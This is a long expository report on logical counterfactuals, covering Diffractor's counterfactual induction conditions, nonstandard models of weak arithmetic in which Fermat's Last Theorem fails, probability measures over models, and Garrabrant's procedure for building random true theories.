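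Suppose the contradiction takes 200 symbols to prove. Georg Cantor's theorem that there are more real numbers than whole numbers takes more than 200 symbols to prove from scratch, so the valuation assigns it a value of about one half. But Cantor had good reason to accept the theorem and none to accept its negation. The theorem also remained provable after mathematicians repaired set theory, which suggests that his reasoning did not depend on the faulty part of the assumptions.

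One reply in the comments was to measure proof length relative to a particular way of searching for proofs. People were slow to find Russell's paradox, so by a human measure the proof of the contradiction was long and the proof of Cantor's theorem was short. This gives the intuitive answer, but the valuation is no longer objective. The value of a sentence would vary from one reasoner to another, and it would change for a reasoner who learned of the paradox from somebody else.

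### Prices for impossible suppositions

*Counterfactual Induction*, the first of three posts that the pseudonymous writer Diffractor published in December 2019, instead builds a valuation from logical induction. In logical induction, traders buy and sell shares in mathematical sentences, and the prices serve as degrees of belief. The post adds a separate set of prices for each supposition, including those that lead to a contradiction.

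Conditional probability, the price of "A and B" divided by the price of A, is an obvious alternative, but traders can easily manipulate it when the price of A is very low. A logical inductor learns to give some false sentences extremely low prices, often long before it could refute them. If the price of "Fermat's theorem is false" has fallen to one in a million, a trader can, at almost no cost, move the price of "Fermat's theorem is false and B" by half a millionth and so change the conditional probability of B by one half. The post also argues that people probably don't reach such judgements by division. When they wonder how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect the price of pencils, they imagine the shortage and its effect on pencils, without first estimating how likely the shortage is.

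The post's first attempt at a definition is

V(B) = (length of the shortest refutation of A and B together) / (length of the shortest refutation of A alone).

Here A is a finite set of sentences, such as "Fermat's theorem is false" together with enough of PA to refute it. In the earlier example, refuting A alone takes a million symbols. With 2+2=5 added, it takes 100, so 2+2=5 gets 0.0001. Adding 2+2=4 doesn't make A easier to refute, so 2+2=4 gets 1. The classification of finite simple groups also gets 1, which is better than the one half it received from the ratio.

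But the negation of the classification gets 1 as well, because refuting it directly means proving the classification, which takes longer than refuting A. In general, if B has little to do with A, both B and not-B get about 1. In ordinary logical induction, market prices settle because traders can profit from a price that keeps drifting up and down. If both B and not-B are worth 1, traders have no sure way to profit from the drift. The definition also gives infinity divided by infinity when A and B have no refutation.

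### The five conditions

The post therefore treats the fraction as an upper limit on a sentence's value and adds the rule that the values of B and not-B must add up to 1. To make this possible, it counts lengths so that if refuting B, given A, takes L symbols and refuting C takes L′, then refuting "B or C" takes at most L + L′.

Two further problems come from sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose B and C are equivalent but so long that the limits do not constrain them. B and not-C could then both have low values. But equivalent sentences have the same market price, so the prices of B and not-C must add up to 1, and a trader who bet against both would make a sure profit. To prevent this, equivalent sentences must have equal values.

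This requirement can conflict with the upper limits. Suppose that, given A, it takes 100 symbols to refute B and 100 to refute C, and that C is equivalent to not-B, but showing this takes another 800. Refuting A alone takes about 1,000 symbols, so the limits on B and C are both 0.1, but the equivalence means their values must add up to 1. The post solves this by changing the denominator to the length of the shortest refutation available after adding to A any sentence that already follows from A by propositional logic. "B or C" is such a sentence, and refuting it takes 200 symbols, so each limit rises to at least 0.5.

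The final conditions on the values V, given A, are:

1. **Upper limit.** V(B) is at most the length of the shortest refutation of A and B, divided by the length of the shortest refutation of A and any one sentence that follows from A by propositional logic.
2. **Equivalence.** Sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic, given A, have the same value.
3. **Excluded middle.** V(B) + V(¬B) = 1.
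4. **Unitarity.** V(A) = 1.
5. **Subadditivity.** V(B) + V(C) ≥ V(B or C).

A refutation of B and a refutation of C together give a refutation of "B or C" by cases, so the value of "B or C" should not exceed the sum of the values of B and C (subadditivity).

The conditions usually allow a range of values. If the new denominator is still about a million, 2+2=5 is worth at most 0.0001 and 2+2=4 at least 0.9999. In case 1, the bound comes from the negation. Given a counterexample to Fermat's theorem, Ribet's argument refutes "every elliptic curve is modular" in 200,000 symbols, so that sentence is worth at most 0.2 and the existence of a non-modular curve at least 0.8. In case 6, the classification can have any value from 0 to 1. This range is a more honest answer than one half, but it means that the conditions allow values that get the case entirely wrong.

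A commenter objected to the denominator because an inconsistent A proves everything, including the contradiction itself, and adding a contradiction to A makes the refutation trivially short. Diffractor answered that the added sentence must follow by propositional logic alone. The series considers only suppositions that propositional logic alone cannot refute. PA together with "Fermat's theorem is false" qualifies, because refuting it requires reasoning about numbers and not only about "and", "or" and "not". The commenter then noted that any sentence that follows from A by propositional logic would get a fraction of 1 or more, which seemed undesirable. This is harmless because the fraction is only an upper limit on the value, not the value itself. It is even necessary, since conditions 2 and 4 require such a sentence to have a value of exactly 1.

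The post also says the conditions don't guarantee that a sentence is worth at least as much as any sentence that implies it, because a simple sentence can be easier to refute than a complicated one that implies it when the implication itself takes work to prove. The conditions do guarantee this for the values, though not for the upper limits. Suppose B implies C by propositional logic, given A.

1. "Not-B or C" then follows from A, so its value is 1.
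2. By subadditivity, V(¬B) + V(C) ≥ 1.
3. V(¬B) is 1 − V(B), so V(C) ≥ V(B).

Diffractor was fairly sure that values satisfying all five conditions always exist, but could prove it only for the first four, and asked readers for counterexamples. The following short argument proves it for all five. We first lower the upper limits where necessary so that no sentence has a higher limit than one it implies. Because refutations combine by cases, these limits are subadditive. Among the functions that stay within the limits, are subadditive, respect implication, and give 1 to A and 0 to a contradiction, we choose a minimal one, V, whose values can't be lowered without breaking a rule. If V(B) + V(¬B) were more than 1, we could lower V(B) to q = 1 − V(¬B), and lower V(C) for every other sentence C to q + V(C and ¬B) wherever that is smaller. The new function would obey the same rules, so V would not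 be minimal. The sum is therefore at most 1, and by subadditivity it is at least 1.

### Four events

Values that satisfy the conditions may not match any probability distribution. The post's example has four events, exactly one of which happens. They could be the four possible values of a remote base-4 digit of pi. The example assigns 1/2 to each event, to each pair ("one of these two happens") and to each triple, and 1 to all four together. Excluded middle holds because the complement of a single event is a triple and the complement of a pair is a pair. Subadditivity holds because two halves add up to 1, the highest value any sentence has. The post assumes that the upper limits and equivalence also hold.

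If the market's prices must be probabilities, the prices of the four single events add up to 1 for any distribution. Their values add up to 2, so a trader who buys all four makes a sure profit of 1.

The post also describes this trade as buying one share in each of the four triples. *Counterfactual Induction (Algorithm Sketch, Fixpoint proof)* explains that a share in this market is a bet against a sentence, which pays the sentence's price minus its value. Each event belongs to three triples, so under any distribution the prices of the triples add up to 3. The triples are worth only 2, so the trader gains 1. The description can look like a mistake because buying the triples in the ordinary sense would lose 1. The two versions of the trade are equivalent because betting against a triple is the same as betting on the one event it leaves out.

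The market can avoid the loss by giving up probabilities too. If it also prices each event, pair and triple at one half, the trader gains nothing.

### What the market can learn

The second post describes an algorithm in which one program searches all proofs in order of length and reports every refutation it finds. It also reports how far it has searched without finding a contradiction in A or in A with a sentence that follows from it by propositional logic. These reports limit the values before anyone has refuted A. Suppose the program has found the 100-symbol refutation of 2+2=5 and has searched up to 10,000 symbols without finding a contradiction in A. The value of 2+2=5 is then at most 0.01. If the search reaches a million symbols without finding one, the limit falls to 0.0001. Traders who bet against 2+2=5 while its price is above the limit make money, and their growing budgets push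 the price down.

The post's main theorem is that the market can always find prices that prevent a sure profit. The proof combines all the traders into one "supertrader", whose trades change continuously with the prices. For any set of trades, some prices minimise the total cost of the sentences the supertrader bets against. By Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices does this for the trades it prompts. The possible values obey the same rules as the prices, so the total value of those sentences cannot be lower than their total price. The supertrader therefore cannot gain, whatever the true values are. Because its trades vary continuously, a program can find prices that limit its gain to any small amount by trying candidates one by one.

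The proof's remaining step is to show that for any permissible values on sentences, there are permissible values on sets of worlds that are no higher. A world settles which of the basic sentences are true. The third post, *Counterfactual Induction (Lemma 4)*, does this through several further lemmas, but the conditions as stated in the second post allow a simpler proof. Equivalent sentences share a value, so a set of worlds can take the value of any sentence true in exactly those worlds. Larger sets must also have values at least as high, which follows from the three-line argument above.

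The values can still be wrong. A commenter asked what happens if B and C each have a proof from the other. Diffractor replied that each should get a high value on the supposition of the other if both proofs are short and both sentences are hard to refute. In such cases, the valuation therefore cannot accept a counterfactual and reject its converse. Eisenstat's second agent is a problem here too. The soundness of PA and the supposition that the agent takes action 1 together refute "the payoff is not 10" in a few lines, while refuting that supposition takes a very long proof. A payoff of 10 must therefore get a value near 1 even if the digit of pi is odd, in which case the correct payoff is 0 and a trader who bet on it would lose money.

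## Arithmetics in which Fermat's theorem fails

If PA refutes "Fermat's theorem is false", anyone who reasons from that supposition within PA has to avoid explosion. One way to do this is to find a structure in which the theorem is false and see what else is true there. By assumption, the theorem is true in every model of PA, but it might be false in a model of some weaker theory W. A first-order theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models (Gödel's completeness theorem), so if W does not prove Fermat's theorem, some model of W contains a counterexample.

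If W includes the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order, the ordinary numbers come first in every model and add and multiply as usual. The counterexample must therefore include at least one nonstandard number, meaning one larger than every ordinary number. For an ordinary exponent such as 3, all three bases must be nonstandard. Suppose x³ + y³ = z³, where x is nonstandard and y is ordinary. Then z is at least x+1, so z³ exceeds x³ by more than 3x², which is larger than y³. According to Gaifman's *Non-standard models in a broader perspective* (2004), Thoralf Skolem introduced nonstandard models of set theory and arithmetic in papers from 1922 to 1934.

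### Which axioms the theorem needs

How weak W has to be depends on which axioms suffice for Fermat's theorem. Only Wiles's proof needs examining, since Cheng and McLarty (2026) note in *On the depth of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that no fundamentally different one exists. Ribet and Wiles don't mention "universes", sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist, but they cite work by the school of Alexander Grothendieck that uses them. McLarty notes that specialists always knew how to avoid universes in particular applications. He has also shown that even Grothendieck's most general tools need only finite order arithmetic, a theory far weaker than ZFC that has the natural numbers, sets of natural numbers, sets of those sets, and so on for any finite number of steps.

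PA has no sets, so moving the proof into PA takes more work. Frey's curve and the earlier material fit easily, and Ribet's argument probably fits too. The main obstacle is the modularity theorem, because a proof in PA would need a finite approximation of it and of every principle behind it. Angus Macintyre sketched such a project in 2011, and McLarty reported in 2024 that nobody had completed it.

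If PA proves Fermat's theorem, so does some strictly weaker theory. A proof uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, and any finite set of them is weaker than PA because PA proves the set's consistency and the set itself cannot. Harvey Friedman conjectured that a much weaker theory, elementary function arithmetic (EFA), is enough. EFA has exponentiation but allows induction only for statements whose quantifiers are bounded. Macintyre saw little evidence that such limited induction would suffice.

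For particular exponents, even weaker axioms may be enough. Glivický and Kala (2016), in *Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics*, report that Stuart Smith proved the theorem for exponents 4, 6 and 10. His proof uses induction only for statements of the form "there are numbers up to this bound such that...", with no further quantifiers.

### Shepherdson's model

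In 1964 John Shepherdson constructed a model of a weaker theory, now called IOpen. IOpen has the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order, but induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Such a formula can compare polynomials, as in x² + 3 ≤ 5y. It cannot express that x is even, because that requires the quantifier in "there is a number whose double is x".

The elements of the model are expressions such as √2·t² − 5t^(1/2) + 7, where t is an infinite quantity. *Completions of Restricted Complexity I, Weak Arithmetical Theories* (2025) describes them as polynomials in fractional powers, with real algebraic numbers as coefficients (real roots of polynomials with integer coefficients). The constant term must be an integer. The highest power of t determines which of two expressions is larger, and the model contains those that are zero or positive. A counterexample to the cubic case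 is then easy to find:

t³ + t³ = (∛2·t)³.

The model contains ∛2·t but not ∛2. This resembles the earlier counterexample in real numbers, 1³ + 1³ = (∛2)³, except that ∛2 is now the ratio of two elements that count as whole numbers under IOpen. The same construction works for every ordinary exponent above 2.

Induction still holds for quantifier-free formulas. Suppose such a formula is true at 0 and false at some later element. It combines finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and each polynomial has finitely many roots, so the formula changes between true and false only finitely often. One can round any root down to an element of the model by dropping the negative powers of t and rounding the constant term. The formula is therefore true at some element and false at the next, so it does not meet the conditions for induction. Glivická and Glivický (2017), in *Shepherdson's theorems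 for fragments of open induction*, give the general result that a structure with the basic laws satisfies IOpen exactly when it can serve as the whole numbers of a field that is algebraically like the real numbers.

Every calculation with ordinary numbers still holds in Shepherdson's model, and each element is still even or odd. But √2 is now a ratio of two of the model's whole numbers, √2·t and t, since (√2·t)² = 2t². These two numbers have no greatest common divisor. The model has no infinite primes, as Berarducci and Otero (2014) note in *A recursive nonstandard model of normal open induction*. For example, t + 1 factors as (t^(1/3) + 1)(t^(2/3) − t^(1/3) + 1). Every prime is therefore smaller than t, so Euclid's theorem that there are primes beyond any given number fails along with Fermat's.

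IOpen has no symbol for powers with a variable exponent, and it is too weak to define them well. One can therefore state Fermat's theorem in it for any fixed exponent, but not for all exponents at once. Kovalyov (2023), in *Analogues of Shepherdson's Theorem for a language with exponentiation*, constructs a model in which xʸ always has a value and quantifier-free induction covers formulas that contain powers. Its elements are series that may also involve logarithms and exponentials of an infinite quantity. Shepherdson's counterexamples also work in this model for every ordinary exponent from 3 up, and √2 is again rational. One can state the whole of Fermat's theorem in this theory, here written IOpen(xʸ), but the theory does not prove it.

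### A second kind of power

Glivický and Kala leave addition and multiplication alone and change exponentiation. They start from a nonstandard structure in which every true first-order sentence about addition and multiplication holds. One can define powers in it as usual, and Fermat's theorem is true of them. Glivický and Kala then add a second power function e(x, y) that obeys the familiar laws, including:

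- e(x, 1) = x
- e(x, y+z) = e(x, y) · e(x, z)
- e(xy, z) = e(x, z) · e(y, z)
- e(e(x, y), z) = e(x, yz)

The first two laws make e(x, n) equal to xⁿ for every ordinary positive n, but they leave some freedom at infinite exponents. Let Q be an infinite number that every ordinary positive number divides. (The construction also requires high powers of 2 to divide it.) Glivický and Kala define e so that 2, 3 and 5 all have the same Q-th power, K. Then:

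e(2, Q+1) + e(3, Q+1) = 2K + 3K = 5K = e(5, Q+1).

The usual Q-th power of 2 is a product of Q twos. Under e, the Q-th power of 2 still has Q prime factors, but they are spread evenly over all primes up to some infinite prime. The same is true of the Q-th powers of 3 and 5. The bases here are small and the exponent is infinite, the reverse of Shepherdson's model.

Every truth about addition and multiplication still holds in this structure, but induction fails for statements about e. Fermat's little theorem, by which every odd prime p divides 2^(p−1) − 1, also fails. Numbers without a common factor can have powers that share one, since e(2, Q) = e(3, Q). The value e(x, y) exists only when y lies within a finite distance of a suitable Q. These exponents form a smaller structure in which e always has a value, but that structure is not even a model of IOpen. If b is a number outside it, the product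 Qb is inside. The formula Qx ≤ Qb then holds at 0, and at x+1 whenever it holds at x, but it fails for large x. Glivický and Kala do not know whether Fermat's last theorem could fail for an e that has a value at every exponent of the original structure.

Catalan's conjecture, which Preda Mihăilescu proved, says that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers. Glivický and Kala show that it remains true for e if the ABC conjecture is true of the ordinary numbers. ABC says that for every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that c < C·r^(1+ε) whenever a + b = c and the three numbers have no common factor, where r is the product of the different primes that divide them. In a number with an infinite e-exponent, the prime factors repeat so often that the number is larger than any ordinary power of their product. Consecutive numbers never share a factor, so ABC applies to them and rules out any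 new solution to Catalan's equation. It does not apply to 2K, 3K and 5K, which share the factor K. If one adds the axiom that numbers without a common factor have e-powers without a common factor, Fermat's theorem is true for e again, given ABC. Shinichi Mochizuki had announced a proof of ABC by the time of the paper, but Glivický and Kala described it as not yet completely verified.

The original structure is a model of PA, which is possible because the counterexample concerns e rather than the powers that PA defines. A number theorist who supposes that Fermat's theorem is false means the usual powers, so one may object that this structure makes a different sentence true.

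### Truth in every model

These constructions suggest a criterion. Let A be "Fermat's theorem is false", and choose a theory W that does not prove the theorem.

"If A were true, B would be true" is acceptable if and only if B is true in every model of W in which A is true.

The models of W in which A is true are the models of W with A as an extra axiom. By the completeness theorem, B therefore passes if and only if W together with A proves B, or equivalently, if W proves A → B. The criterion is again provable implication, with W in place of PA.

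The change removes explosion. W does not refute A, so it never proves both A → B and A → ¬B, and 2+2=5 stays excluded however long the deduction. Proof length could not meet this requirement. The table shows the verdicts for two choices of W. In the second, "power" in the antecedent means e.

| Consequent | IOpen(xʸ) | All truths about + and ×, with laws for e |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some elliptic curve is not modular | no known proof; hard even to state | rejected |
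| 2. 2+2=4 | accepted | accepted |
| 3. 2+2=5 | rejected | rejected |
| 4. A trivial rewording is false | accepted | accepted |
| 5. 3³+4³=5³ | rejected | rejected |
| 6. The classification of finite simple groups holds | no known proof | accepted |

Cases 2, 3 and 5 are finite calculations that both theories can carry out. Both also refute every other candidate that can be written in digits, however long, so in both the counterexample must lie among nonstandard numbers. In case 4, the version with fractions passes in both theories. The version restricted to odd prime exponents is harder, because IOpen(xʸ) does not prove Fermat's result on fourth powers.

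The two theories differ on which exponents can have solutions. In Kovalyov's model the exponent 3 has a solution, so IOpen(xʸ) does not support the claim that the smallest exponent with a solution would be at least 11. The second theory supports that claim and also excludes every larger finite exponent. A counterexample can still have an infinite exponent, even when every proven case is kept.

For case 6, IOpen(xʸ) is too weak to handle finite groups in general, because it cannot encode long lists as single numbers. If some of its models with a counterexample satisfy an encoded version of the classification and others do not, the criterion accepts neither the classification nor its negation. A probability measure over the models could at least assign the classification a probability. With the second theory, the criterion accepts the classification simply because it is true.

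That theory gets case 1 wrong for the same reason. If modularity has an accurate version in arithmetic, the modularity theorem is one of the truths it keeps, and every elliptic curve stays modular. The curve that Frey's recipe gives for 2, 3 and 5 is

Y² = X(X − 2K)(X + 3K).

In Glivický and Kala's construction, K is a perfect square, so a change of scale turns this into the ordinary elliptic curve Y² = X(X − 2)(X + 3). Ribet's argument cannot show that this curve is non-modular, because it relies on genuine n-th powers with no common factor.

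To support case 1, W would have to prove Ribet's half of the argument without proving that Frey's curve is modular. Nobody knows how much induction either half requires, so we cannot yet search the standard theories weaker than PA for one that does this. We could add Ribet's theorem to a weak theory as an axiom, but that would stipulate the verdict on case 1.

### Choosing the weaker theory

Requiring the axioms of W to be true is not enough. The sentence "if Fermat's theorem is false, then √2 is rational" is true as a material conditional, because Fermat's theorem is true. If we add it to IOpen(xʸ), Kovalyov's model satisfies the enlarged theory, so that theory still does not prove Fermat's theorem. But the criterion now accepts that √2 would be rational if the theorem were false. The same method works for any consequent B that is true in at least one model of W containing a counterexample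 to the theorem.

There is also no strongest true theory that leaves Fermat's theorem unproved. Suppose that B is true in some models of W with a counterexample and false in others. We can add either A → B or A → ¬B to W. Both additions are true, and neither enlarged theory proves Fermat's theorem, but a theory containing both would refute A. Choosing between them therefore requires a criterion other than truth and strength.

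One might restrict the choice to standard theories, ranked by how much induction they allow, and take the strongest that does not prove Fermat's theorem. Nobody knows which one that is, but if Friedman's conjecture is right, it is weaker than EFA. Weaker theories also prove less of ordinary arithmetic. *Diophantine equations in fragments in arithmetic* lists equations that an even weaker system of Shepherdson's leaves open, including 2x + 1 = 2y, whose solution would give a number that is both even and odd.

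The choice of W must also change with the antecedent. IOpen proves that 0 is not 1, so for the antecedent 0=1 it is no better than PA. If we drop the axiom that 0 is not a successor and keep the rest of PA, the only structure in which 0=1 holds is the one with a single element. 2+2=5 is true in that structure, so the criterion accepts "if 0 were 1, 2+2 would be 5" and rejects the opposite. Neither provable implication in PA nor the comparison of proof lengths does both.

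This dependence is a serious drawback for decision theory. Fermat's theorem is about infinitely many numbers, and a weak theory can fail to prove it while still proving the correct result of every particular calculation. But the action of a program that halts is the result of one finite calculation, which even IOpen can check. IOpen therefore refutes "the program takes the other action", and adding that statement makes everything provable again. To suppose that the program acts differently, one would have to choose a W that doesn't prove some correct sum or product of ordinary numbers, and the supposition doesn't specify which.

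## Probability measures over models and complete theories

One could spread probability over many theories in which Fermat's theorem fails, instead of choosing a single weaker arithmetic. A consequence B would then be acceptable to the degree that the likely theories contain it.

### How sentences get probabilities

Every sentence of a language is either true or false in a given model. If we give models weights that add up to 1, the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. With infinitely many models, we assign the weights to sets of models, and such a weighting is called a measure. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit Rudolf Carnap with the first programme of this kind, for a language without quantifiers, and credit Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) with extending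 the approach to full first-order languages.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, start from the sentences instead. A function μ from sentences to numbers of at least 0 is a probability if it obeys two rules:

- If B is true in every model, then μ(B) = 1.
- If B and C cannot both be true, then μ(B or C) = μ(B) + μ(C).

They prove that each measure over models yields such a function and that, if the language has countably many symbols, each such function comes from exactly one measure over models.

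Two different models can make exactly the same sentences true, so we can put the weights on complete theories instead of models. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. For example, suppose two complete theories extend PA, and we give weight 0.9 to the one that contains "PA is consistent" and 0.1 to the one that contains its negation. Then "PA is consistent" has probability 0.9, and 2+2=4 has probability 1.

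### The zero in the denominator

The obvious way to evaluate a counterfactual with such a measure is conditional probability:

μ(B given A) = μ(A and B) / μ(A).

Hutter and colleagues define this only if μ(A) > 0. Let A be "Fermat's theorem is false", and suppose every axiom of PA has probability 1.

1. A proof of Fermat's theorem in PA uses finitely many axioms. Each of them fails with probability 0, so the chance that at least one fails is also 0.
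2. Fermat's theorem is true in every model of those axioms, so its probability is 1.
3. A therefore has probability 0, and so does "A and B", whatever B is.
4. The conditional probability of B is 0/0, which is undefined.

Provable implication accepts every Fermat conditional, whereas conditional probability gives none of them a value if PA's axioms are certain, whichever measure we choose. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, for instance, picks the probabilities that score best against an adversary who chooses the model, but the conditional probabilities are still 0/0.

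We could leave a little doubt about the axioms, but the answer would then depend on how we distributed that doubt. If one axiom had a one in a thousand chance of failing and the others one in a billion, conditioning on A would normally make it almost certain that the first axiom was the one that failed, so we would have to decide in advance which part of arithmetic to distrust.

The measures of Gaifman and Snir give probability 0 to a counterexample to Fermat's theorem, even without a proof of the theorem. Their models all contain just the ordinary natural numbers and differ only in "empirical" matters, such as whether the thirteenth toss of a coin lands heads, so a purely arithmetical sentence has probability 1 if true and 0 if false.

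Gaifman's condition has the same effect here. It requires the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. If a counterexample to Fermat's theorem had positive probability, some finite list of candidates would have a positive probability of including one. But finite calculations rule out every candidate on the list. So a measure that meets the condition and assigns probability 1 to the results of finite calculations gives A probability 0.

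Hutter and colleagues have a good reason to want the condition, since they prove that a measure must meet it to learn a wide class of general claims from their instances. But for counterfactuals about Fermat's theorem, we need a measure that violates the condition, because given A, it must be certain that a counterexample exists even though each particular candidate, such as 3, 4 and 5, almost certainly fails.

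Another option is to drop the assumption that a reasoner's probabilities reflect everything that follows from the axioms. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013) describes a mathematician who considers only a finite set of sentences and whose probabilities need to be consistent only within that set. If no proof of Fermat's theorem fits in the set, A can have a positive probability. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) allows two logically equivalent sentences to have different probabilities. The ordinary formula then works, but only until the reasoner learns the proof.

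### Random theories

A also gets a positive probability if we do not assume the axioms of arithmetic, since "+" can then stand for any operation. Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a suitable model, choose one such model for each, and give the i-th model the weight 1/(i(i+1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, and each sentence's probability is at least the weight of its model. If A were the thousandth sentence, its probability would be at least one in 1,001,000. But the construction doesn't specify which model to choose for A, so we could choose one in which 2+2 is 5.

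Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) proposed a less arbitrary measure, based on building theories at random. A process endlessly draws random sentences, with short ones more likely than long ones, and discards any that contradict those it has already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the resulting theory contains it. A program can approximate these probabilities by building many random theories and spending more and more time searching each for contradictions.

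This measure doesn't evaluate the Fermat conditionals either. If the process starts with PA's axioms, it never admits A. If it starts with nothing, it can admit A, but it can also admit "2+2 is not 4", whose only disadvantage compared with "2+2=4" is that it is slightly longer. For the Fermat conditionals, we want arithmetic to stay as it is except where it conflicts with A.

### Garrabrant's procedure

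Garrabrant changed the process so that it starts with A and afterwards admits only truths:

1. Begin with a theory that contains only the antecedent A. (A must not contradict pure logic. "Fermat's theorem is false" and "0=1" both qualify.)
2. Draw a sentence at random. The chance of drawing a given sentence is proportional to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits it takes to write.
3. Add the sentence if it is true of the natural numbers and consistent with the theory so far. Otherwise discard it.
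4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.
5. The probability of B given A is the chance that the final theory proves B.

This avoids dividing by the probability of A. It also avoids explosion, because A never meets all the axioms that refute it. To show that the results obey the laws of probability, Garrabrant proves that the final theory is complete with probability 1:

1. The final theory is consistent. A proof of a contradiction would use finitely many sentences, so the theory would already have been inconsistent at some finite stage, and step 3 of the procedure prevents that.
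2. Take any sentence B. Either B or not-B is true of the natural numbers. Let C be the true one.
3. C has a positive chance at every draw, so the procedure draws it sooner or later with probability 1.
4. At that point, either C joins the theory or the theory already refutes C. In both cases the theory settles B.
5. There are countably many sentences, so with probability 1 the final theory settles all of them.

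Each run produces a complete theory, so the procedure defines a probability distribution over complete theories. The usual laws of probability follow. For example, if B and C cannot both be true, no run contains both, so the probability of "B or C" is the sum of their probabilities. A has probability 1 because every run contains it. The probabilities of the ten possible values of a remote digit of pi therefore add up to 1, unlike those given by the ratio of proof lengths.

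### Which truths the procedure gives up

When A is "Fermat's theorem is false", a truth C contradicts A and the truths kept so far exactly when C and those truths together prove Fermat's theorem. So the procedure collects truths in random order and discards any that would complete a proof of the theorem. It ends with A and a set of truths that would prove the theorem if any other truth were added.

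There are many such sets, since the theory can keep only one of the true material conditionals "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B". The choice between them was arbitrary for the weaker arithmetics, but here it depends on the order of the draws. Among truths that jointly prove Fermat's theorem, the last one drawn must be left out, and that is most often the longest.

The procedure also handles the Lean proof, whose links all seemed acceptable together under the comparison of proof lengths. The theory in each run is consistent, so at least one link must fail every time. Different links can fail in different runs, so each link can have a high probability without contradiction.

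### The six conditionals

Garrabrant did not work through the Fermat conditionals, and the estimates below are this report's own. They assume a language with 16 symbols, including one for powers, so that each symbol takes four bits and each extra symbol makes a sentence 16 times less likely. With S for "the successor of", Fermat's theorem takes 32 symbols:

∀a∀b∀c∀n ¬ Sa^SSSn + Sb^SSSn = Sc^SSSn.

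| Consequent | Probability | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some elliptic curve is not modular | unknown, possibly near 0 | whether axioms for Ribet's half of the proof arrive before modularity |
| 2. 2+2=4 | near 1 | short laws of addition |
| 3. 2+2=5 | near 0 | its rival is much shorter |
| 4. A trivial rewording is false | near 1 | short laws that link the two versions |
| 5. 3³+4³=5³ | near 0 | short laws of arithmetic |
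| 6. The classification of finite simple groups holds | near 1 | it is true, and no short truth links it to Fermat's theorem |

In cases 2 and 3, the basic laws of addition take 7 and 15 symbols, so they usually enter early, and 2+2=4 follows from them. But the sentence "if Fermat's theorem is false, then 2+2=5" is also true as a material conditional. If the procedure drew it before anything that excludes 2+2=5, it would keep it, and 2+2 would be 5 in that run. This is unlikely only because the sentence is over 30 symbols longer than "2+2 is not 5", which makes the chance of drawing it first less than one in 10³⁶. (A few other truths would have the same effect, but they are also long, unless Fermat's theorem follows from some much shorter truth.) Once a run contains "2+2 is not 5", no further deduction can make 2+2=5 true in it.

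Garrabrant saw it as an advantage of the procedure that equivalent proof systems should give the same results, which is not true of proof length. However, the results depend on notation. If the language had a single symbol for Fermat's theorem, the bad conditional would be only two symbols longer than "2+2 is not 5", and the chance of drawing it first would rise to about one in 250.

The procedure may draw a rewording of Fermat's theorem, since the rewording is also true. By then the theory usually contains the short laws needed to derive the original from the rewording, so the procedure has to discard the rewording. It probably also discards the version restricted to odd prime exponents, which was a problem for IOpen(xʸ), because the result on fourth powers can enter the theory just by being true.

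In case 5, a few short laws refute 3³+4³=5³ and every other candidate counterexample that one can write in digits. These laws are consistent with A, so they usually remain, and the counterexample is a nonstandard number in almost every run.

The procedure does better than proof length on case 6. It excludes the classification of finite simple groups only if the truths collected so far prove that the classification implies Fermat's theorem. The obvious truth of this kind is "if Fermat's theorem is false, the classification fails", which again is over 30 symbols longer than the classification. This comparison doesn't depend on the length of the classification's proof, so even a truth that PA could not prove would be protected in the same way.

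The procedure also gives a good answer for the antecedent 0=1. Applying the successor operation repeatedly to both sides makes all numerals equal, so 2+2=5 becomes equivalent to 0+0=0, a truth of five symbols. The shortest truths that conflict with it under this antecedent, such as "0+0 is not 1", take seven. A rough count gives "if 0 were 1, 2+2 would be 5" a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.58 in the invented example for the ratio of proof lengths.

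### Modularity against Ribet

Case 1 is harder because Ribet's result, "if Fermat's theorem is false, some elliptic curve is not modular", has the same form as the bad conditional in case 3, "if Fermat's theorem is false, then 2+2=5". If Fermat's theorem is assumed false, Ribet's result is inconsistent with the modularity theorem, just as the bad conditional is inconsistent with "2+2 is not 5". The modularity theorem is true, and it is shorter than Ribet's result because it does not mention Fermat's equation. If the procedure had to choose between only these two sentences, it would nearly always keep the modularity theorem, and case 1 would have a probability close to 0.

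Ribet's result differs in having a proof that does not go through a proof of Fermat's theorem, so the procedure can reach it from other truths without drawing the result itself. Garrabrant hoped that this would happen whenever A and B are complex sentences and B has a simple proof from A. The procedure would then probably collect enough simple axioms for the proof before it considered B itself, and B would follow. Short proofs would then lead to high probabilities, in the spirit of his earlier conjecture. He expected this to work in one direction only, so that B could be likely given A without A being likely given B. He stressed that he had proved none of this and that his intuitions might be badly wrong.

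The modularity theorem is a complex sentence, since stating it in arithmetic requires defining newforms or something equivalent. This gives the procedure time to add simple axioms first. But the route from Frey's curve to Ribet's conclusion isn't simple, and modularity has a proof too. If PA proves both halves of the argument, the procedure cannot keep all the axioms that the two proofs use. Case 1 passes in runs where the procedure adds the axioms for Ribet's half first. In runs where the theory already contains modularity, or axioms that prove it, the procedure must discard some lemma of Ribet's argument, and all elliptic curves remain modular. There is no way yet to estimate how often each happens.

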